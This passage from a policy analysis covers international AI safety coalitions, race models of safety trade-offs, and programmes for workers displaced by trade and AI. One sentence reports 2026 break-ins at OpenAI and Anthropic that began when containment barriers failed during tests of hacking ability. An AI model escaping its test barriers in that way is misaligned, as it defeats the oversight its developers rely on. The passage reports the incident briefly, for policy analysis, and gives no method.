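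But a coalition of middle powers would control only some of these. Of the five places where the essential chip suppliers are based, only the Netherlands signed the September call. An embargo on Dutch lithography machines would also not affect the millions of chips already installed.

The later penalties are also hard to believe. Canada sends most of its exports to the United States, and American officials know that completely isolating the United States would ruin Canada's economy long before it ruined their own. The self-defence clause raises the same doubt as the Protective Actions in MIRI's draft, because the most likely targets have nuclear weapons and most middle powers do not. The first steps are easier to believe, because several governments could coordinate export controls and conditions on market access without wrecking their own economies.

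Even the drafters think the plan depends on timing. A superpower that believes superintelligence is close and would bring total victory might accept almost any temporary loss. Trade pressure is most likely to work while superintelligence still looks distant, but that is also when voters have the least reason to pay for it.

### When partial coverage lowers the total risk

Suppose, purely for illustration, that five developers each have a 2 per cent chance a year of causing a serious accident, and that the accidents are independent. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. Rules that halve the risk at three of the companies bring it down to

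1 − 0.99³ × 0.98² ≈ 6.8 per cent.

This assumes that the other two companies behave as before. If risky work moves to them (leakage), or if they cut corners to exploit their rivals' slower pace, their risk might double to 4 per cent each. The total would then be 10.6 per cent, which is worse than having no rules. The break-even point is about 3.5 per cent each. When the risks are small, simple addition gives roughly the same answer. Three companies have each removed one percentage point, so the other two can each add one and a half before the gain is gone.

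The margin grows quickly as rules cover more developers.

| Developers covered, out of five | Total risk if the others do not change | Risk at each uncovered developer that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.8% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 5.9% |

With four developers covered, the remaining one would have to become nearly three times as dangerous to undo the benefit. An extra signatory therefore helps both by becoming safer itself and by leaving fewer places where dangerous work can move.

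Leakage is less likely in practice than the example suggests. Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call, but they offer models in Europe, so the AI Act covers them anyway. A frontier project also needs a huge data centre and scarce specialists, so it cannot move as easily as a bank account. Leakage from released products to internal research is probably the greater danger, since it requires no move. A company could spend longer on tests before release, as the rules demand, and meanwhile use the untested model in its own laboratory.

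It is also doubtful that accidents at different developers are independent. The 2026 break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic both began when barriers failed in tests of hacking ability. If several developers use similar test environments, one fault can cause accidents at all of them, and a standard that corrects the fault may help even companies that never signed up to it.

### What changes the behaviour of those outside

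A race could also make developers outside the rules more dangerous, even if they take over no work. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the best-known model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a skill level c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

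Take two teams that know each other's skill, with the leader ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. That pays whenever s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which is what the follower gets if it lets the leader win. To stay ahead, the leader can therefore afford a safety level of only

s = Δ/e,

or full safety if the gap is larger than e. With a gap of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader settles for 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can afford 0.6 and the chance drops to 40 per cent.

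Adding a legal minimum for safety to the original model shows when more care by one side raises the total risk. The table keeps the gap at 0.3 and enmity at 1.

| Legal minimum | Who must meet it | Who wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | Leader | 70% |
| 0.5 | Leader only | Follower | 80% |
| 0.8 | Leader only | Follower | 50% |
| 0.5 | Both | Leader | 20% |

A minimum of 0.5 for the leader alone makes matters worse. The follower can win, but only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. A stricter minimum of 0.8 slows the leader so much that the follower can win with a safety level of almost 0.5, which is better than having no rule. In general, a one-sided minimum does harm when it lies between Δ/e and Δ + Δ/e, here between 0.3 and 0.6, because it is high enough to make the leader lose but too low to let the follower win carefully. If the same minimum of 0.5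 binds both teams, the follower cannot cut its safety below 0.5, so the leader can raise its own to almost 0.8 and still win.

The result depends on the follower wanting to be as safe as it can be while still winning. A company that is careless by habit would not take more care because its rival had slowed down, and the strict one-sided rule would let it win. The model also assumes that a single winner ends the race, whereas in the five-developer calculation all of them can operate for years. If second place still earns good money, as it does in today's market, a follower has less reason to take risks.

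*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, studies rival states that can each trade safety for a better chance of winning, when an accident by either harms both. This shared danger can also lead one state to take more care when the other does. A government has little reason to be careful if it expects its rival to cause a catastrophe anyway, but it has more reason once the rival becomes safer, because its own care is then more likely to prevent a disaster.

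In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) go further and argue that the usual reasons for racing are reasons to stop. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, rivals have cause to start a war to prevent it, and haste makes a loss of control more likely. A state that accepted this would not speed up when others adopted rules. But it would have to believe in the danger as firmly as in the benefits of winning, and Trump, for one, has shown more interest in winning.

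The main reason for concern about developers outside the rules may be how small the performance gap between competitors is. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He concludes that giving up safeguards is not worth it, because a country gains only a few months' lead. For the two countries together he is surely right. In the race model, though, the leader has the least room for safety when the gap is small, because a small change can decide who wins. Each country can therefore be tempted to drop its safeguards even when both would be worse off.

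### Shared standards or false reassurance

Even a non-binding pledge might help by making clear what governments and companies can expect of one another. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) draws on experiments in which players pay into a common fund to avoid a disaster. When players do not know how much money is needed, cooperation collapses, even if they understand the stakes and want to cooperate.

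For example, suppose ten governments will each lose 20 units unless their shared fund reaches 100. If nine have paid 10 each, the last government saves 20 by paying 10, so it pays. Now suppose the necessary amount is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150. Each unit paid beyond 50 lowers the chance of this loss by 1 percentage point, which is worth 0.2 units to the government that pays it and 2 units to all ten together. Since the unit costs more than the 0.2 its payer gains, no government pays, although all would gain if they all did. Free riding returns because the last government's contribution no longer decides whether the fund is large enough.

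Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and governments would file plans for what they would do if a given danger appeared. Those with good plans might get easier access to public computing resources, and those who failed to act on their plans could forfeit a deposit. He argues that where no institution can enforce promises, such arrangements should be compared with having no coordination at all, and that they may well be better than that.

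The September call would offer this benefit only if its signatories named specific capability thresholds at which they would meet. Incident reporting also needs offices that can receive and pass on reports. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assesses 24 countries and finds that fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven, have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

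In the race model, telling rival teams where they stand can make disaster more likely. When skills range evenly from 0 to 1 and two equally hostile teams know neither their own skill nor their rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. When both know both skills, the average chance rises to 67 per cent, because a leader with a close rival cuts corners. Reports of accidents and methods for containing agents are therefore safer to exchange than scores that show who is ahead. These kinds of information are hard to separate in practice, since a test of whether a model can break into a hospital's network also reveals how capable the model is.

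Critics of the coalitions fear the signatures will replace action. Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch says a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carry on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws now, with billions in fines or prison for executives, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against a race to superintelligence, welcomed the September call but asked every country to license AI companies, hold them liable, and shut out those that fail basic safety requirements. Its president makes the case in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

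A weak pledge can do more harm than good if it delays a stronger rule. Suppose the pledge lowers the 9.6 per cent risk in the earlier example by half a percentage point for a year, while a binding rule for three of the five developers would lower it by 2.8 points. The pledge is then worth signing if the chance that it delays the rule by a year is below about 18 per cent (0.5 divided by 2.8). If the rule covered all five developers, the pledge would justify only a small chance of delay.

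So far there is little sign that the coalitions have made anyone complacent. The September call led to promises from ten companies within seven weeks, and the Commission kept questioning OpenAI and Anthropic while both were preparing to sign in Paris. The EU's experience also shows that having a partial rule can make its weaknesses easier to see. Because the law requires incident reports, Virkkunen could tell that some were missing when she read about other cases in the press. In a country with no reporting duty, nobody would have a list of reported incidents to compare with press coverage.

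The danger of false reassurance is greatest when no law backs a pledge. France, Finland and the Netherlands cannot themselves enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, but the Commission can act against a company that breaks its testing pledge, at least once the company's model is on the European market. A government without such a law has only the signed pledge, which it can too easily present to voters as protection.

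## What past programmes did for displaced workers

A government can prepare its workers for job loss without an international agreement, and rich countries have tried it often enough to provide evidence. The closest well-studied parallel to displacement by AI is the surge of Chinese imports into the United States after 2000. By 2011 the surge had eliminated 2.4 million American jobs, including 1 million factory jobs, according to MIT's *Q&A* with the economist David Autor.

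### How long the affected areas took to recover

Economists once expected such losses to spread thinly. A displaced furniture worker in North Carolina would move to another industry or city, and wages would adjust a little everywhere. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, tested this across 722 commuting zones, local labour markets covering the mainland United States. They measured each zone's exposure by how fast Chinese imports grew in the industries that employed its people. Imports can also grow because Americans are buying more, so they used China's sales to eight other rich countries to isolate the growth caused by China itself. They compared more exposed zones with less exposed ones, year by year, until 2019.

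Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but the areas exposed to it had still not recovered nine years later. Import competition reduced the share of working-age adults with a manufacturing job by about 1.5 percentage points, more than half of the total fall in that share. It reduced the share with any job by about 86 per cent as much. Few people moved away, apart from immigrants and adults aged 25 to 39.

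Places with few graduates did worst. Hickory and Raleigh, both in North Carolina, were among the most exposed 5 per cent of zones. But in 2000, manufacturing employed 43 per cent of working-age adults in Hickory and 17 per cent in Raleigh, while 16 per cent had a degree in Hickory and 34 per cent in Raleigh. The effect on income per head had almost disappeared by 2016 in zones with more graduates than the median, but it lasted in the others.

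This method compares places with one another, so it cannot measure the national effect. Cheaper goods also helped everyone, but even with a high estimate of that benefit, Autor and colleagues calculate that 82 zones with 6 per cent of the population ended up poorer.

The later study *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used payroll records to follow individual workers as well as places. The table shows its estimates for an area whose exposure was one standard deviation above average. The job figures are percentages of the area's working-age population in 2000, and the employment rate is in percentage points.

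| Change since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate | −1.4 | just over −1 |

The number of jobs more than recovered, but the employment rate stayed down because the population grew faster than employment. Both studies found this lasting fall in the employment rate. The rebound in jobs is less certain, because the 2021 study found no such population growth.

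Most of the new jobs were in health care, schools, shops and restaurants. They went largely to women, graduates, immigrants and people who had been under 18 in 2000. People who had worked in the factories in 2000 were almost as likely to have a job in 2019 as factory workers elsewhere, but more of them had moved into low-paying industries. The number of local jobs recovered fully even though many displaced workers never did.

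Government help for these workers was small and mostly took the form of pensions, disability benefits and medical cover, which support people who have stopped working. In a 2013 study, Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated that every 1,000 dollars of extra Chinese imports per worker raised government transfers by about 58 dollars a person. Only 23 cents of that came from the programme Congress created for workers who lost their jobs to trade.

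### Whether retraining worked

Under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a group of laid-off workers, or someone acting for them, petitioned the US Labor Department, and an investigator decided whether foreign trade had caused the layoffs. If so, TAA paid for retraining and extended the workers' unemployment benefits, for up to two years if they trained full-time.

Two studies of TAA reach almost opposite conclusions. One, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), is an official evaluation led by the research firm Mathematica. It compared participants with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits. Participants earned less at first, as expected while they were studying, but they still earned somewhat less in the fourth year. A companion study put the net cost to society at roughly 54,000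 dollars per participant. Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, which urged Congress to let the programme expire, noted that three earlier evaluations had also found it ineffective.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, found a gain of about 50,000 dollars in earnings per worker over ten years. He had records on some 300,000 workers, whose petitions were assigned in groups, almost at random, to investigators who differed in how readily they approved them. In an invented example, a lenient investigator approves 80 per cent of petitions and a strict one approves 60 per cent of very similar petitions. If workers whose cases went to the lenient investigator later earn 10,000 dollars more on average, the 20-percentage-point difference in approvals must account for it, so the effect per approved worker is 10,000 / 0.2, or 50,000 dollars.

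Hyman's comparison is the more convincing of the two. People who find a new job quickly rarely enrol in TAA, so participants tend to have worse prospects, and matching them with others of the same age and past pay does not fully correct for this. Many of Mathematica's participants also finished their courses during the recession that began in December 2007, whereas people in the comparison group had often gone back to work before it. But the annual gain Hyman found had faded to nothing by the tenth year, and the estimate applies to borderline petitions on which investigators might disagree. It also leaves out the cost of the training.

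TAA often trained people for work they did not get. In Mathematica's evaluation, only about 37 per cent of trainees later worked in the occupation they had trained for. Some American charities avoid this by asking local firms in one industry, such as information technology or health care, which skills they are short of. The charities then run courses in those skills and help graduates get hired. Lawrence Katz of Harvard and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of four such programmes and found that they raised earnings by 12 to 34 per cent, mainly by getting people into better-paid industries.

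Those effects are very large for a training programme, but they come from selected applicants. In one of the trials, providers accepted only about one in five of the people they screened. Most participants were low-paid workers or young adults who had little to lose by changing occupation, unlike a 50-year-old who has spent decades in one trade. A programme that accepted every displaced worker would probably achieve less, and employers in one city can hire only a limited number of new technicians.

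### Wage insurance

A displaced worker who finds a new job often earns less in it, and wage insurance pays part of the difference. From 2002, TAA offered it to workers aged 50 or over as an alternative to training. The insurance paid half the gap between old and new pay for up to two years, and in later years the law capped the total at $10,000.

A machinist who earned 48,000 dollars a year and took a job at 36,000 would receive half the difference, 6,000 dollars a year, from wage insurance until she reached the 10,000-dollar cap after 20 months. Her income would be 42,000 dollars a year while the payments lasted and 36,000 afterwards. Over two years, the payments would replace about 42 per cent of the 24,000 dollars she lost in wages. They would give her a reason to take the job now, although she might have found a better one by searching longer.

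In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Kovak and Leive measured the effect of wage insurance by comparing people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, using data on 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. Other rules also change at 50, notably those for disability benefits, so they subtracted the difference between the same two age groups at firms whose Trade Adjustment Assistance petitions the Labor Department had refused.

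Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. This effect disappeared after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over 18,000 dollars more, not counting the insurance payments. Workers just too young to qualify earned an average of 68,630 dollars over the same four years. The gain came almost entirely from returning to work sooner. Eligible workers were no more likely to change industry or move, and the jobs they found do not seem to have been worse.

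The programme also paid for itself, because people who return to work sooner claim less in benefits and pay more in tax. Suppose each eligible worker claims 5,200 dollars less in unemployment benefits and pays 20 per cent tax on the extra 18,000. The government is then 8,800 dollars better off per eligible worker. If 40 per cent of them draw the full 10,000 dollars, payments average only 4,000. (All of these figures except the 18,000 and the cap are invented.)

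This saving depended partly on how generous TAA's other benefits were. The alternative to wage insurance was up to two years of extended unemployment benefits, so the government saved a lot whenever a worker returned to work quickly. A state with short unemployment benefits would save less.

Hyman and colleagues also warn that their calculation assumes a programme too small to affect the wider labour market. If a subsidised worker takes a job that another unemployed person would have got, the government saves nothing on the pair. In the example, wage insurance stops paying for itself once about 55 per cent of the extra work is taken from other workers. That is unlikely when one factory closes in a large city, but much more likely when thousands of people with the same skills are looking for work at once.

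Wage insurance has done worse where the rules kept people out. A Canadian trial paid 75 per cent of the gap between old and new wages but required participants to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and many could not. A German scheme for people over 50 made them apply before they started the new job. Take-up was low in both, so the estimated effects were modest or very uncertain. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), which uses data from Virginia, found that wage insurance and retraining may have similar long-run effects on earnings and employment. Wage insurance produces those effects sooner and does not require anyone to predict which occupations will be hiring.

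### Short-time work in Germany

Germany's best-known policy takes effect before anybody loses a job. Under Kurzarbeit, or short-time work, a firm with too little business can keep employees who know the work by cutting their hours. The federal employment agency replaces 60 per cent of the take-home pay they lose, or 67 per cent if they have children. An employee without children who normally takes home 2,500 euros and goes down to half her hours gets 1,250 from the firm and 750 from the agency, which together make up 80 per cent of her usual income.

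In 2009 German output fell by about 5 per cent, yet unemployment hardly rose. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) credits Kurzarbeit, a subsidy for short-time work, and calls Germany the only G7 country to avoid rising unemployment in the crisis. At the peak, almost 1.5 million workers were on the scheme. Economists' estimates of the jobs it saved that year run from about 200,000 to over 400,000, which suggests that many of the firms that received the subsidy would have kept their staff anyway. German firms had other reasons to keep workers. Many employees could take saved-up overtime as time off, and employers had hired cautiously before the crisis.

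Kurzarbeit's speed is perhaps the easiest part to copy. The scheme was already in permanent law and the employment agency already dealt with the firms, so payments could start within weeks. By contrast, a petition for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) could be filed only once layoffs had happened or were on the way, and the investigator then had 40 days to decide.

Keeping people in their old jobs helps only if the work comes back. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais studied Italy's short-time work scheme, which subsidises workers whose hours are cut, by comparing firms just above and below the size at which they qualified. The subsidy saved many jobs while it lasted, but the effect disappeared once it ended, because many of the firms were already weak and their business did not recover.

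### If AI removes many occupations at once

Chinese imports hit a fairly narrow group of industries, and other kinds of work were growing when factory workers lost their jobs. If AI displaced accountants, translators and programmers in the same few years, only some of the findings above would still apply.

Retraining would suffer most. Suppose a course costs 30,000 dollars, including the pay a student gives up, and raises later pay by 6,000 dollars a year for ten years. If the new occupation is safe, the worker gains 60,000. But if there is a 20 per cent chance each year that AI takes over that occupation too, the expected gain is

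6,000 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) / 0.2 ≈ 26,800 dollars,

which is less than the course cost. The break-even risk is about 17 per cent a year. AI Frontiers concedes that nobody yet knows which industries displaced workers should retrain for. Courses designed with employers have an advantage here, because employers usually know what they need next year, but even they may not know what they will need in five. Short courses are therefore a safer bet than long ones.

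Wage insurance would carry over better, as long as there is other work to take. It needs no forecast, and it could cover a displaced accountant as easily as a machinist. But it gives nothing to someone who finds no job, and two years of payments do little for a person whose skills have permanently lost their value. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* explains that long-serving employees lose so much partly because some of what they know is useful only to their old employer. A welder whose factory closes can still weld somewhere else, but if AI replaces a whole occupation, knowledge that used to transfer between employers becomes worthless too.

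Short-time work schemes such as Kurzarbeit suit temporary falls in demand rather than displacement by AI. They could still help if job losses from AI come in bursts. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that up to 90 per cent of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. In such a year, officials could not easily distinguish firms whose orders will return from firms that are about to automate. Short-time work would give both kinds of firm some time, but some of the money would go to jobs that will disappear anyway.

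The places that adjusted best to Chinese imports may not be the ones that adjust best to AI. Places with many graduates did relatively well after the import shock, and much of the later job growth went to graduates and young people entering the labour market. AI threatens office work that graduates do, and AI Frontiers lists early-career employees among the groups at risk. Raleigh's graduate workforce, an advantage in 2000, could be a weakness this time. Recovery will probably be slow again. Most workers displaced by Chinese imports stayed where they were, and local employment rates were still depressed almost two decades after China joined the World Trade Organization. A government that budgets for a two-year transition is likely to run out of money long before its workers have adjusted.

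Trade Adjustment Assistance helped only people who could show that they had lost their jobs because of trade, although, as Autor and colleagues point out, losing a job presumably hurts as much whatever the cause. The cause would be harder to establish with AI, because an employer may simply stop hiring, or cite weak sales for layoffs that software made possible. A benefit open to all displaced workers removes the need for this proof but costs more.

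### Why governments promise compensation and then cut it

Even a programme that works may not last. Suppose a reform leaves its winners 100 units better off and its losers 40 worse off. If the winners promise to pay the losers 50, both sides stand to gain and should agree. But once the reform passes, the losers can no longer block it, and the winners gain 50 by breaking their promise. Losers who foresee this will agree only if they think the chance of being paid is at least 80 per cent (40 divided by 50). Economists call such a promise time-inconsistent, because those who make it have no reason to keep it when the time comes.

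*Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980) lists three goals for the US programme (TAA): easing the transition, compensating for injury, and relieving political pressure for protectionism. Congress created TAA in 1962 in the law that gave President Kennedy wide powers to cut tariffs, but set such strict conditions that no worker qualified until 1969. It relaxed the conditions in 1974, when President Ford needed new negotiating powers. Spending reached $1.6 billion in 1980, and Congress cut it drastically the following year at President Reagan's request. Congress expanded TAA in 2002 and 2011 and renewed it in 2015, each time alongside trade bills.

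Congress did not renew Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 2022. From 1 July the Labor Department could no longer approve new groups of workers, though those already approved kept their benefits. No large trade deal was before Congress, so supporters of trade no longer needed the votes that compensation used to win. But the lapse was only partly a broken promise. Some Republicans would renew TAA only together with new negotiating powers, which President Biden had not requested. Unemployment was also very low, and opponents could cite Mathematica's results, while the study showing that TAA's wage insurance paid for itself did not come out until May 2024. TAA had also lasted for 60 years, and its usual failing in that time was that it was too small.

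Displaced workers may have even less bargaining power with AI. Congress had to vote on tariff cuts, which gave opponents something to trade, but a company can replace its bookkeepers with software without a vote. AI developers do want other things from legislators, such as permits for data centres, and a government could ask them to contribute to a fund in return. The government will have the most bargaining power before it grants the permits.

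This is an argument for building programmes early, while workers still have some leverage and officials have time to set up the offices. But an early programme will look wasteful during the years when few people claim, and TAA shows how easily a later Congress can cut its funding. Kurzarbeit has lasted much better. Workers and employers pay for it through the same contributions that fund unemployment benefits, almost any firm might need it, and it continues unless parliament votes to end it. TAA served a small group of people, many members of Congress had few of them in their districts, and it needed a fresh vote every few years. A benefit reserved for people displaced by AI would start with similarly narrow political support, at least until there were enough of them to swing an election.

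## Plans of 2026 for workers displaced by AI in the United States and China

Politicians in Washington and Beijing have drawn up plans for larger job losses from AI, though in late 2026 the workers it had displaced were still too few to stand out in national statistics. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, wrote in October that AI had not yet displaced American workers on a large scale and that most of the job cuts linked to it were in technology. According to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), researchers disagree about how AI has affected jobs so far, partly because many other things also affect hiring.

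### What the labour data show

The best-known evidence of harm comes from the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare occupations that AI affects heavily with less exposed ones. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026) cites their results from November 2025, which show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to others since the release of ChatGPT, while older workers saw no such change. The economists' August 2026 update puts the gap at 19 per cent, though its title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

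The 16 per cent decline is relative to employment in less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 16 per cent of these people lost their jobs. If youth employment grew by 10 per cent in the less exposed occupations and shrank by 7.6 per cent in the exposed ones, the relative decline would be 16 per cent, because 0.924 / 1.10 = 0.84. Firms can cause such a decline by hiring fewer graduates, without dismissing anyone.

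The gap can also be serious for young people and yet almost undetectable in national figures. Suppose that workers aged 22 to 25 hold 8 per cent of all jobs and that a quarter of them work in the most exposed occupations. A 19 per cent shortfall in that group is about 0.4 per cent of all jobs, and some of the people affected will have found other work.

In Denmark, by contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on workers' pay or hours up to 2024. They linked official records to a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and compared those who used chatbots with those who did not. The data ruled out average effects larger than one or two per cent.

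The Danish and American findings conflict less than they seem to. The main Danish comparison follows people who already had jobs, so it provides little evidence about graduates whom firms never hired. It also ends before companies began to use AI agents widely. The American gap may have causes besides AI. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, and many of the most exposed young workers are programmers. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. When Meta laid off 8,000 people in May 2026, citing a shift to AI, outsiders could not tell how many of those jobs AI had taken over.

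### Three camps and how to tell which is right

Tawil, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, sorts the forecasts into three camps. He suggests tracking how well AI performs real work, how quickly the first companies adopt it, and whether it helps workers or replaces them. The last column of the table applies his indicators to each camp.

| Camp | What it expects | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
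| The alarmed | AI replaces much office work within about ten years | Firms spend more on AI while pay and hiring fall in exposed occupations |
| The patient | AI changes work gradually, over decades | AI does better on tests, but firms are slow to rely on it |
| The excited | AI creates more work than it removes | Firms spend more on AI while pay and hiring rise in exposed occupations |

Both people alarmed about job loss and those who saw less urgency could cite test results from spring 2026. On 220 professional tasks of a kind that took experts about seven hours on average, judges rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as good as or better than a human's 83 per cent of the time. But on freelance projects that take a person several days, the best system matched human quality in only about 4 per cent of cases.

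Some of this evidence is already out of date. The patient camp also pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles on which the best AI model scored below 1 per cent in March. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent on the standard version of the test, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. That weakens the claim that AI cannot plan in new situations. It has less bearing on the camp's other arguments, that AI makes errors people must check for and that companies take years to reorganise their work.

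The excited camp's argument depends heavily on how much more people buy when a service gets cheaper. If AI halves the hours lawyers spend on a contract and clients order 50 per cent more contracts, lawyers' total hours still fall by a quarter (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). Orders would have to double to keep hours level. Tawil cites a study of Finnish firms that raised employment by 23 per cent after adopting industrial automation, because they used the machines to make new products. He also cites hand-weaving, where mechanised looms cut both wages and jobs.

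It is also possible that first one camp and then the other will be right. AI might spread slowly for years until a breakthrough removes the main obstacles, and jobs could then disappear quickly. A government that had taken the slow years as proof that the camp urging patience was right would be unprepared.

### The case for preparing at home first

A country can improve its unemployment insurance without another country's agreement, and the improvement remains useful even if fears about AI turn out to be wrong. A benefit that pays a bookkeeper replaced by software will also pay a waiter whose restaurant closes in a pandemic. A treaty on frontier AI is much less useful if frontier AI proves fairly safe.

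The pandemic also showed why governments need to build these systems before a crisis. In March 2020 Congress wanted to replace lost wages in full, but many state computer systems could not calculate a set percentage of each person's previous pay, so Congress added a flat 600 dollars a week instead. Someone who had earned 600 dollars a week and qualified for 300 in state benefits received 900, while someone who had earned 2,000 and qualified for 500 received 1,100. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, later estimated that fraud in pandemic unemployment programmes had cost at least 100 billion dollars. Michele Evermore of the Century Foundation, a think tank, argues in KTVZ's *Wyden, colleagues introduce bill to overhaul unemployment insurance* (2023) that states should make permanent repairs while the economy is strong and they have time to work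 carefully.

Suppose that better systems cost 2 billion dollars and would save 30 billion in a crisis by reducing fraud and targeting payments better. They are worth building if the chance of such a crisis during their lifetime is above 1 in 15. These figures are invented, but fraud alone cost so much in the pandemic that the savings could well be this large relative to the cost.

The main objection is that nobody knows what kind of disruption to prepare for. A few months of benefits suit someone who will soon find similar work, but do little for a translator whose occupation has disappeared. If paid work became scarce everywhere, even a good job search would often fail. Spending on the wrong programme also leaves less money for a suitable one.

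*Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of the disruption is "no excuse" for failing to pass policies that can help workers today. This is convincing for measures that are useful in any case, such as repairing unemployment insurance, but less so for expensive ones that make sense only if AI displaces millions of people.

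Legislators can write a trigger into law, so that a benefit starts or grows when a chosen statistic crosses a threshold. The government then pays for a large programme only if the disruption comes. Tawil recommends that researchers identify such thresholds now. A trigger also reduces the risk of broken promises, because workers do not need a new vote when the crisis arrives, although a later Congress could still repeal the law.

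A trigger needs accurate data, and the United States has poor data on how companies use AI. A Census Bureau survey records whether businesses use it but not how much or for what. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* describes a bill by the Democrat Mark Warner and the Republican Ted Budd that would have the Labor Department build a database within 180 days of the bill becoming law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft support the bill. But companies could decline to take part, and those replacing the most workers may have the least reason to volunteer. The figures could then understate displacement, and a trigger based on them would come too late.

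### Senator Wyden's draft

Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released the most detailed American proposal on 23 October 2026. His draft Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would overhaul unemployment insurance, which states mostly run under their own rules, and add help for people displaced by AI. The Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and Senators Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren co-sponsor the draft, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

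The draft would extend ordinary unemployment insurance to more kinds of workers and create a jobseeker's allowance for people still not covered, including gig workers, who do individual jobs without being employees. Only about one in four unemployed Americans receives benefits, according to Common Dreams' *AI Is Changing Work*, an opinion article in favour of reform. The share without benefits is lower among displaced workers, since the unemployed also include people who quit and people looking for their first job.

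The best evidence of harm so far, from Stanford, concerns people at the start of their careers. A graduate who has never held a job has no earnings record and usually cannot claim unemployment insurance, so longer ordinary benefits would not help. The version of the bill that Wyden introduced in 2023 had a jobseeker's allowance of 250 dollars a week, which covered people entering the labour market. The new allowance could help first-time jobseekers if it covers them too.

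The draft would also set national minimum standards for benefits. Wyden's announcement gives no amounts, but the 2023 bill would have required every state to offer 26 weeks of benefits and replace 75 per cent of wages. For years Florida paid at most 275 dollars a week, for as little as 12 weeks when unemployment was low. A bookkeeper who had earned 1,000 dollars a week would receive 3,300 dollars in total on those terms, but could receive up to 19,500 dollars under the 2023 bill.

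More generous benefits cost more, and people who receive them tend to take somewhat longer to find work. The extra time may help a displaced bookkeeper if she uses it to find a job that suits her. But the longer she is out of work, the harder it may be to persuade an employer to hire her.

Workers can now usually claim unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that the draft would double this to 52 weeks if unemployment jumps. The trigger, according to Blake, is an unemployment rate of 8.5 per cent. Since the mid-1980s, the national rate has been that high only in the years after the 2008 financial crisis and for a few months in 2020.

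That is a good threshold for a deep recession but a poor one for displacement by AI. In a labour force of about 170 million, raising unemployment from, for example, 4.5 to 8.5 per cent would require 6.8 million more people to be unemployed at the same time. Even if everyone who lost a job to Chinese imports by 2011 had been unemployed at once, the national rate would have risen by only about 1.6 percentage points. AI could therefore ruin several large occupations without triggering the extra weeks. The official rate also excludes people who give up looking for work, which would make the threshold even harder to reach.

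The draft would create a programme called Transition Wages specifically to support people displaced by AI while they retrain. Blake writes that they could receive up to 26 additional weeks of support and, citing the Washington newspaper Roll Call, that the bill would provide income support for up to two years and a trial of tuition aid. As under Trade Adjustment Assistance, officials would have to establish why each person lost their job. Wyden's announcement does not mention wage insurance, although it has a better record than most retraining. Without it, a displaced worker who can get a lower-paid job straight away might be better off financially, for a time, staying in a course.

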